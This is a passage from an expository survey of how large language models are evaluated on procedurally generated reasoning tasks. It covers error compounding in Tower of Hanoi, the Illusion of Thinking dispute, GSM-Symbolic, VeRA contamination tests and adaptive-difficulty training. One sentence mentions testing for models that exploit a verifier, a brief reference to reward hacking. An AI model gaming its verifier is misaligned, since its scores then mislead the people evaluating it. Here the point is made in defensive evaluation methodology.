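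Stojanovski and colleagues take the 22-point gap between o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick as a sign that RLVR produces qualitatively different capabilities, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than RLVR. Comparing one model with and without extended reasoning, as in the Flash comparison, removes most of those differences. However, it measures the effect of reasoning at test time, not the effect of the training that made the reasoning useful.

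The scores also fell sharply between the easy and the hard configurations.

| Category | Change for o3-mini, in points | Change for DeepSeek-R1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −71.9 | −61.8 |
| Graphs | −33.8 | −29.6 |
| Geometry | −33.1 | −11.8 |
| Algorithms | −25.6 | −27.9 |

Stojanovski and colleagues infer from these falls that current models have "shallow competencies". They suggest that models may be learning to recognize and apply solution templates instead of developing robust strategies. The inference holds only if a model with a robust strategy would decline gradually. That is false for many generated tasks, because harder problems are often longer and any mistake makes the answer wrong.

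In the task of reading a square matrix in spiral order, the model must copy at most 100 numbers in the easy configuration and between 625 and 2,500 in the hard one. Even if a model used the correct procedure at every size and copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time, the share of problems it got entirely right would fall from about 90% for the largest easy problems to 54% for the smallest hard ones and 8% for the largest.

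### How a constant error rate produces a cliff

The effect is more extreme in the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, N disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

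If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, if its errors are independent, and if it never repairs one, the probability that it completes the shortest solution is

P(success) = p^(2^N − 1)

This formula gives the following success rates.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
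| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A model that makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks but only 2% with 12, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Making errors ten times rarer would delay this drop by only a little more than three disks, because adding three disks requires about eight times as many moves.

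How steeply success falls as N grows also depends on the puzzle. In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty square between them, and the player must swap the two colors. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for 12 checkers of each color. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would succeed 85% of the time, compared with 2% for Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks. The two curves differ so much only because the same increase in N adds far more moves in Tower of Hanoi than in Checker Jumping.

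*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same point about long tasks in general. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but it makes failure almost certain over many thousands of moves. A cliff alone therefore can't show whether a model lacks a method or has one and occasionally slips, though this doesn't prove that occasional slips cause real cliffs.

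### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about such a sharp drop in accuracy began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the reasoning models of the time failed on simple puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. The researchers, at Apple, chose puzzles because they could vary the size while keeping the rules the same, which the usual mathematics benchmarks don't allow. They also suspected that models had seen those benchmarks in training.

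Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another person's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. The researchers took 25 samples per model for each size of puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A simulator then carried out the proposed moves one by one and recorded the first illegal one. Any legal route to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

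Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of closely related models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, which largely isolated the effect of that reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, extended reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both versions fell to nearly zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

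Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of it written by the model Claude Opus. His clearest objection was that some River Crossing problems had no solution. A three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules, but the experiment included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of their models already failed at three pairs, which need just 11 moves.

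Lawsen also argues that the Tower of Hanoi results partly measured how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, a full list takes around 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a 13-disk solution could not fit within the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse they reported began at seven or eight disks, and the list for eight needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that they cut the list short even though they had room to continue, and quotes one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

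The simulator's records are evidence against early stopping as the main explanation for the failures. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, after about 100 of 1,023. If a model had listed correct moves and then stopped early, the simulator would have found no illegal move. Early stopping may still explain some failures on the largest puzzles and part of the drop in tokens, which the error-rate formula doesn't cover.

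A constant error rate also does not fit the same records. A first error around move 50 implies a rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The error rate per move must therefore rise as disks are added, either because the text gets longer or because the model handles larger puzzles differently.

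Shojaee and colleagues report two further experiments as evidence against the idea that long answers merely give a model more chances to make a mistake. In the first, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier. With eight disks it never succeeded, compared with 18.2% of the time under normal sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause of the errors, but a model that always picks the most probable token can still make mistakes, and they can still accumulate.

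The second experiment put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm is a short recursive procedure that produces every move. The model no longer had to find the method but still failed at about the same puzzle size, so its difficulty lay at least partly in carrying the method out. When critics objected that models already know this algorithm, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping. There they supplied a search that tries possible moves in turn and backs out of dead ends. Running such a search by hand can take far more steps than the answer contains, so a failure to benefit from it is weak evidence about whether a model can follow simple instructions.

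An error rate of 0.1% per move cannot explain the three-pair River Crossing result, because it would still leave success at about 99% over 11 moves. The models must have been making a different kind of mistake. In this puzzle the player has to search for a safe sequence of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues show Claude 3.7 Sonnet misreading the safety rule in its reasoning. They suggest that models have seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, the result is evidence that the models depended on familiar material, which is closer to the original claim than anything in the Tower of Hanoi data.

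### Later re-runs

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Shojaee and colleagues had not used, with ten trials per setting. They limited River Crossing to solvable cases. The model had little trouble with the two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, so not all reasoning models of 2025 failed at three pairs. With a four-person boat, it succeeded even with 100 pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, the most pairs that a boat of that size can get across. Few sequences of crossings solve that case, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle.

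For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the output limit by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, not in the length of the output. Their experiment rules out a shortage of tokens, but errors can still compound, because an eight-disk solution needs at least 255 correct moves however many prompts they are spread over. When two copies of the model worked together in a dialogue, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

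Ten trials also leave wide margins of error. A model that succeeds in all ten may have a true success rate of only 75%, and one that fails in all ten may have a rate as high as 25%. This uncertainty can't explain the contrast between failure at eight disks and success with 100 pairs, but it could explain smaller differences between neighboring settings.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the idea of accumulating errors more directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. Their Tower of Hanoi prompt gives a rule for which disk to move at each step. They also labeled the disks in random order so that the model couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. Since the model didn't have to find a solution, they attribute the collapse to small errors rather than a failure of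 reasoning.

They also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. In their model, small inaccuracies arise in *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model selects relevant parts of the preceding text. These inaccuracies build up over a task of length c, and the answer goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. The predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

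where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. The parameter r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If accuracy is 98% at some length, it is then only 22% at four times that length. A constant error rate would still give about 92%. Accumulating noise therefore produces a flat stretch followed by a steeper fall, which looks even more like a sudden collapse.

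The formula fits most of the results well, but it has two adjustable parameters, and a different assumption about how fast the noise grows fits about equally well. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The formula failed completely in one case, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with the length of the numbers. It fitted again when Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods. Their tasks all have a simple repetitive solution, so the results apply much more to the Tower of Hanoi than to River Crossing. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to mistakes in executing a plan that is trivial or already in the prompt.

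Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) defend the original interpretation in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some complexity threshold. They hypothesize that genuine algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly, and they conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

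The paper's own mathematics undermines this use of the results. For the Tower of Hanoi, Utsho and colleagues give the same formula as above, in which success equals p raised to the number of moves, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A model that executes the right algorithm with a small error rate would therefore fail their test for algorithmic reasoning. They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy declines most steeply. Every falling curve has such a point, so finding a threshold does not show that the fall is abrupt.

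These experiments are a good way to measure how a model's performance changes with a parameter that the researcher controls. An engineer who needs correct lists of 200 moves can use the results to judge whether a given model is good enough. But the results don't show how the model produces its answers, since recall, search and a correct algorithm with occasional slips can all produce the same performance curve. Identifying the method requires other evidence, such as where the first error occurs, or whether performance changes when the researcher supplies the algorithm or relabels the disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

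### What a suite average means

A score such as o3-mini's 63.5% combines results from many tasks. A simple average gives every task equal weight, so it depends on which tasks the authors wrote and how they divided them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an algebra task and 30% on a graph task, while model B scores 60% and 55%. A leads by 60% to 57.5%. If the graph task is split into three similar ones, A's average drops to 45% and B's to about 56%, which puts B ahead. *Gym-V* instead averages the columns of its results table, which gives each category the same weight however many environments it contains.

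The difficulty settings are just as arbitrary. Because Reasoning Gym defines "hard" separately for each task, o3-mini's drops of 71.9 points on code and 25.6 on algorithms can't show which skill is more fragile. With easier settings for code, algorithms might show the larger drop. The 63.5% score is an average over one list of tasks at one set of parameters, so it doesn't measure general reasoning ability. It is most useful for comparing models that took the same test.

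Even that comparison is subject to sampling error. If a model's true accuracy on a task is 50% and the test has n problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 50 problems, the number that Stojanovski and colleagues use per test set in some of their training experiments, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 95% margin is twice that, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The standard error is 10 points with 25 samples, as in *The Illusion of Thinking*, and 3.5 points with the 200 that Sileo and colleagues used for GPT-5. When two models are tested on separate sets of 50 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 15 points on a single task may well be chance.

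An average over many tasks is much more precise than a score on one task. With 100 tasks of 50 problems each, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.7 points. This precision applies only to the tasks in the suite. If accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, a different set of 100 tasks drawn from the same pool would typically move the average by about 3 or 4 points. Real suites aren't random draws from any pool, so this figure is a rough guide.

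Giving every model the same problems ensures that none gets an easier set by chance, although a model's answers may still vary from run to run. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated suite about arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn, tests 42 combinations of model and reasoning setting on the same frozen set of 1,440 instances. A frozen set can leak into later training data, in which case the researchers have to generate a new one. A faulty verifier can also shift a score in the same direction every time, and neither adding problems nor freezing the set averages out that error.

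### Tests with code execution

All the results so far are for models that had to produce the answer themselves. Lawsen also asked several models for something else: a program, in the language Lua, that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. A Python version shows why the task is so much easier:

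```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(source, "->", target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. The same program prints seven moves for three disks and 32,767 for 15, so the number of disks no longer controls how hard the problem is for the model. The test now measures whether the model can write a correct program, and it may have memorized the one for this puzzle.

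Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software would give the right answer, but the teacher wants to see whether the student understands. That is a good reason to ban tools in a study of step-by-step execution, but a model that fails without them may still understand the puzzle. A person who can write the program above might also lose track in a list of 1,023 moves. Lawsen's result, a correct program for a famous puzzle, is evidence that the model knows the algorithm, but not that it could have worked one out.

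Code execution helps with other tasks to different degrees. A single line of Python can spell a word of any length backward. On Reasoning Core's questions about tables, a model with access to DuckDB could run the same query that the generator ran, so it would only have to turn the question into a query. Finding a Hamiltonian path in a large graph is hard even with a computer, but a model that can run code would fail only at a much higher difficulty level. In a visual task, the model would still have to read the picture correctly before a program could help. A suite's average score therefore depends more on reading and programming, and less on carrying out steps carefully, when models can execute code.

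## What fresh instances protect against, and what they do not

Researchers often prefer generated tests to fixed benchmarks because a model is unlikely to have trained on a problem that a program has just written. But a model can be familiar with a test problem in three ways. It may have trained on the *instance* itself, such as "sort 41, 7, 19, 88, 3". It may have trained on other instances of the same *problem type*, here sorting whole numbers. Or it may have trained on the output of the same *generator*, which has its own wording, range of numbers and regularities, such as only producing Hamiltonian path problems in which a path exists. Fresh sampling removes only the first kind of familiarity, and only if the generator can produce far more instances than the model has trained on.

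### How often instances repeat

Stojanovski and colleagues write that Reasoning Gym eliminates concerns about memorization by "ensuring that no two generated instances are identical". Random sampling alone can't ensure this. If an environment has K equally likely instances, the probability that a random test instance was among n random training draws is

1 − (1 − 1/K)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/K)

An addition task with two-digit numbers has 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible ordered pairs. After 10,000 random training draws, about 71% of random test instances will have already appeared in training. If 23 + 47 and 47 + 23 count as the same problem, the figure is about 91%. Adding a digit to both numbers makes the space 100 times larger.

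| Numbers to add | Possible pairs | Test instances seen after 10,000 draws | After 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits each | 8,100 | 71% | almost 100% |
| 3 digits each | 810,000 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 4 digits each | 81,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Repeats are therefore mostly a problem at easy levels. A directed graph with three vertices, the size at level 0 of RLVE-Gym's Hamiltonian path environment, has only 64 possible sets of edges. One with eight vertices, the size at level 5, has about 7 × 10^16.

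The 4 × 4 Sudoku generator described earlier is an exception. Many of its swaps have the same effect as relabeling the digits, so it reaches only 96 of the 288 valid grids. With eight empty cells, it can produce about 1.2 million puzzles (96 grids × 12,870 ways to choose the empty cells). With 12 empty cells, it can produce only about 175,000, so the puzzles with the most empty cells repeat most often. The small number of solutions matters more than the repeats. About 500 training puzzles would on average cover all 96 solutions, and a model could then solve a new puzzle by recalling a grid that fits the clues.

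### Keeping training and test instances apart

The simplest precaution is to use different random seeds for training and testing, but this does not lower the 71% above, which already assumes independent draws. A careless numbering scheme can be much worse. Suppose a program creates instance i from the seed s + i. A test set with s = 1 then contains almost the same instances as a training set with s = 0, shifted by one place. A program can avoid this by hashing several identifiers together to get each seed, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *VeRA*, a system that turns benchmark problems into generators.

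Deduplication deletes every test instance that also occurs in training. The program first has to put instances into a standard form, or it will miss duplicates such as 23 + 47 and 47 + 23, or two graphs that differ only in the names of their vertices. After 10,000 draws, about 700 of the 8,100 ordered pairs would remain unseen in either order, leaving about 365 different problems, which is enough for a test. But training on 23 + 46 and 24 + 47 still makes 23 + 47 much easier for a model.

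A researcher can also hold out part of the parameter range, for example by training on lists of 3 to 8 numbers and testing on lists of 9 to 12. No test list can then match a training list, but the test lists are longer, so a lower score may reflect only their length. Holding out values inside the range, such as every sum that includes a number from 40 to 49, keeps the difficulty about the same.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

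To test whether a model has memorized an existing benchmark, a researcher can also turn the published questions into templates and compare the model's scores on the originals with its scores on new versions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and set conditions on the values, such as divisibility, to keep the answers whole numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

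Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 87.0% on the original questions to 79.1% on the new ones, and an early Mistral 7B model's fell from 42.0% to 30.5%. GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was toward the high end of the scores on the 50 new sets. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

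Their best-known result came from a different test, which added an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 77.4% on such questions, compared with 96.0% on the originals, and Phi-3-mini fell from 85.0% to 18.0%. This test shows that models are easily distracted, but it is weak evidence about whether they had memorized the originals, because the added clause changes the problem.

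In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticized the comparison with new numbers on statistical grounds. They objected first to the emphasis on how much scores varied among the 50 sets. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the 3.0 reported for Gemma 2 9B.

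They also found that the new questions could be harder. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues give as an example, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, but the original question has 62, so the template can't reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, but it comes from a single template. The estimated difference for Llama 3 8B is only 0.8 points.

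The third objection concerns the significance test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. That score rests on only 100 questions and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points for most of the models. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledge that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't accept those assumptions.

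Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each question its own difficulty and treats its 50 versions as related. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Across the whole dataset, the new questions used larger numbers, and after they adjusted for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. One model, Phi-2, no longer did significantly worse on the new questions when it could write code to do the arithmetic.

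A non-significant result doesn't show that a model's accuracy stayed the same. At a 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so some of these models were probably less accurate on the new versions. But the reasons seem to differ between models, and larger numbers in the new versions account for part of the change. The results are weak evidence for a general claim about whether language models reason, and they come from models that are now old and mostly small.

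### VeRA

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their templates by hand. In VeRA, the language model GPT-5 reads a benchmark problem and writes a template, a generator and a program that computes the answer. The answer program must return the known answer for the original numbers. If a check fails, GPT-5 can revise its work, with up to 20 attempts per problem. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K test questions cost about $100, and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, cost about $11 each.

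Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, collecting five answers to each problem. They used GSM8K, two years of the AIME, and Beyond-AIME, whose problems are about as hard as the AIME's but have circulated much less widely.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Mean accuracy, originals | Mean accuracy, new versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | 1 of 16 |
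| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 16 of 16 |

Six expert auditors solved the new AIME and Beyond-AIME problems without seeing the code and accepted all 220. Eleven of these restated the original problems because GPT-5 had failed to produce a working generator. The auditors found no errors in the other 209, which implies an error rate of at most about 1.4% with 95% confidence, so wrong answer keys can't explain a drop of 14 points.

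Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with specific AIME problems. The steady scores on Beyond-AIME suggest that GPT-5's rewriting doesn't generally make hard problems harder. Scores fell more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, which fits the idea that the older problems had more time to spread. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the generators instead, scores on AIME 2024 again fell about twice as far as those on AIME 2025.

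However, a new version can be harder even if it is solved by the same method. One AIME problem asks about rotations of an octagon with randomly colored vertices. The new version uses a 12-gon, so the solver must consider groups of up to six vertices of one color instead of four. Gemini 3 Pro handled groups of up to four correctly but failed at five. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model carrying over the structure of the original solution, but the new problem also requires more work. They found that the wording and numbers had changed by similar amounts for the two AIME years, but they acknowledge that this doesn't measure difficulty.

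Each AIME year also has only 30 problems. The confidence interval for the fall in 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, accounts for variation between models but not between problems. If the effect of rewriting varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 30 problems would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the 14-point fall in 2024, but a plausible one for the 7-point fall in 2025. Agreement among the 16 models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all took the same problems. Cheng and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which the researcher also converts problems published after every model's training ended. If familiarity explains the fall, scores should not fall on those problems.

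VeRA can also create harder problems by changing the computation. These have no known answer to check against, and the auditors initially accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 (75%). The rejected problems had faults such as ambiguous questions, programs that mishandled boundary cases, and parameter values that made the problem trivial. Repairs raised the accepted share to 95%. A generator for new versions of a known problem may therefore need little human review, but one for new kinds of problem still needs a lot.

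### Random calculations as a clean control

Contamination can also distort experiments on training. In 2025, some researchers reported that even random or wrong rewards improved Qwen2.5 models on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the benchmarks were in the models' training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test set. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

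For a clean comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. They generated 1,000 different problems for each number of steps. For the training experiments, they split the 5-step and 10-step sets into 700 training problems and 300 validation problems each.

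The answers are often long decimals, so a model would rarely earn a reward that required an exact match. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

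With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best reward the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which were weaker on the 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which favor wrong answers, made performance collapse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct didn't exceed its own best of 16 even with correct rewards.

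The study makes a strong case that Qwen2.5 had memorized much of MATH-500, and that random rewards don't teach it arithmetic. It is less conclusive about whether memorization explains all the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Besides being freshly generated, RandomCalculation uses bare expressions instead of varied questions and a graded reward instead of a binary one. New versions of the MATH-500 problems would have been a closer control.

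RandomCalculation also avoids contamination only at the level of individual problems. The model was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others from the same generator, so the gain under correct rewards shows that it got better at this type of calculation. That was enough to compare the rewards, but not to support a claim about general mathematical ability.

### When generators become training data

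The same limit applies to any public generator that developers use for training. NVIDIA, for example, lists Reasoning Gym among the training environments for Nemotron 3 Super. If someone now tests that model on Reasoning Gym, the problems may all be new, but the model was trained on at least some of the same problem types, using output from the same generators. Its score is still a fair estimate of how it would do on more problems of the same kind. But if someone compares that score with the score of a model that never trained on the suite, the difference reflects practice as well as reasoning ability.

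Outsiders often can't tell which models have had this practice because, as Ivanova and colleagues note, many developers disclose little about the overlap between training and test data. Publishing a new benchmark's templates can give later models the same practice. Mirzadeh and colleagues released the GSM-Symbolic templates in 2024, so a recent model's score on that benchmark may reflect practice on questions meant to rule out memorization.

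Practice on generated problems can have narrow effects. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates, each with one more clause than the GSM8K original. Accuracy rose slightly on other templates with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. This is one experiment with a small model, but a researcher who had tested only problems with one extra clause would have missed the drop.

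A researcher can write a second generator for the same problem type to test whether a model has learned to solve that type or is only familiar with the first generator. For example, a Sudoku generator that draws from all 288 grids would expose a model that had learned only 96 of them, and a set of graphs in which some have no Hamiltonian path would expose a model that had learned to assume one exists. The related method of isomorphic perturbation testing uses equivalent versions of one problem to detect models that exploit a verifier.

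To test a model on problem types it hasn't practiced, researchers have to hold out whole environments. Cheng and colleagues recommend stating whether a test uses new instances from families the model trained on or instances from families it never saw, because the two tests measure different things. The second condition can be hard to meet with public suites because some of them share tasks. Both Reasoning Gym and RLVE-Gym include Sudoku, so a model trained only on RLVE-Gym has still practiced part of the Reasoning Gym test. Researchers therefore have to compare the two suites' task lists.

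## Experiments on adjusting difficulty during training

A generator can produce problems of any difficulty, so anyone training a model on them has to choose how hard they should be. Under GRPO, this choice determines how much the model can learn, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and the trainer samples G independent rollouts, each scored 1 or 0. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a *mixed group*, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

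P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a trainer keeps only mixed groups, those with both correct and incorrect rollouts, it needs to sample an average of 1/P(mixed) prompts for each one it keeps. With eight rollouts per prompt, that is about one prompt at a success rate of 50%, and about 13 prompts, or more than 100 rollouts, at 1%.

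The formula applies to a single problem, so the average success rate at a level is only a rough guide. If a model always solves half the problems at a level and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but no group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure the *effective prompt ratio*, the share of prompts whose rollouts don't all receive the same reward. With partial credit, this ratio can be high even when every answer is wrong, so it measures how often training gets a signal but not the quality of that signal.

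### Reasoning Gym's curriculum test

Stojanovski and colleagues tried a simple curriculum on one task, spelling words backward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under two conditions. In the first, words started at three letters and became longer whenever the model's success rate exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. In the second, the generator drew words of all lengths uniformly from the start. After one pass through the training data, they tested both models on 500 held-out examples of all lengths. They report that the model trained with the curriculum learned faster and did better, even on the longest words.

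Stojanovski and colleagues report this result in words and as a plot of training rewards, without test scores. The plot somewhat favors the curriculum, because a model that practices on three-letter words can earn high rewards before it can handle long ones. The held-out test avoids this problem, but they mention no repeat runs, so the difference might be smaller with another random seed.

Spelling backward is also an unusually favorable task for a curriculum, because the same procedure works at every length and each extra letter adds only one step. A larger Sudoku may require new techniques, and in a suite of 100 tasks the difficulty levels have to suit many different kinds of problems. An experiment with one easy task and one small model can show that a curriculum sometimes helps, but not how often or by how much.

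### RLVE's algorithm

Zeng and colleagues apply a similar rule separately to each environment in RLVE-Gym. Training in an environment uses levels from ℓ to h, both of which start at 0. For level h, the rule tracks the number of rollouts so far, b, and the number that were correct, a. With the default settings and 16 rollouts per problem, the rule works as follows.

```
start with l = 0, h = 0, a = 0, b = 0

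for each new problem:
    draw a level d at random from l to h
    sample 16 rollouts and score them
    if d = h:
        add 16 to b
        add the number of correct rollouts to a

after each model update, if b is at least 128:
    if a / b is at least 0.9:
        h = h + 1
        if the range covers more than 4 levels:
            l = h - 3
    reset a and b to 0
```

Each successful check adds one harder level. The range grows from level 0 alone to levels 0–3, then slides to 1–4, 2–5 and so on. Without this *sliding window*, the range would keep growing and the model would see fewer and fewer problems near the limit of its ability. The level can rise indefinitely but never falls, even if the model later gets worse. By contrast, the sample configuration for Reasoning Gym includes a failure threshold of 10%, presumably for lowering the level.

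A check can use as few as eight problems, so a model may pass by luck. If its true accuracy is 85% and all 128 rollouts are independent, it has about a 4% chance of reaching 90%. But rollouts for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the model always solves 85% of problems and never solves the rest. It then passes only when it can solve all eight, which happens 27% of the time. Since a failed check has no penalty, such a model will eventually move up.

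The rule can also be slow. When Zeng and colleagues train on 256 environments at once, they sample 384 prompts at a time, or 1.5 per environment on average. Once an environment uses four difficulty levels, only a quarter of its prompts come from the top level, so collecting eight top-level prompts takes about 21 rounds of sampling.

### Adaptive and static difficulty

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on a single environment, either Sorting or Multiplication, where higher levels use numbers with more digits. They compared adaptive difficulty with sampling levels uniformly from one of three static ranges (0–1, 0–20 or 0–100). They measured accuracy on 4,000 new problems from the same environment, at levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments, at levels 0 to 4.

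With levels 0–1, the model eventually mastered everything in the range, so the effective prompt ratio fell to zero and learning stopped. With a range too hard to master in the available time, the ratio stayed above zero but well below the ratio under adaptive training, and accuracy suffered on both tests. The adaptive rule kept the highest ratio and did better on the held-out environments. On the trained environment, it matched or beat the 0–20 range, even though that range covered almost exactly the levels in the test.

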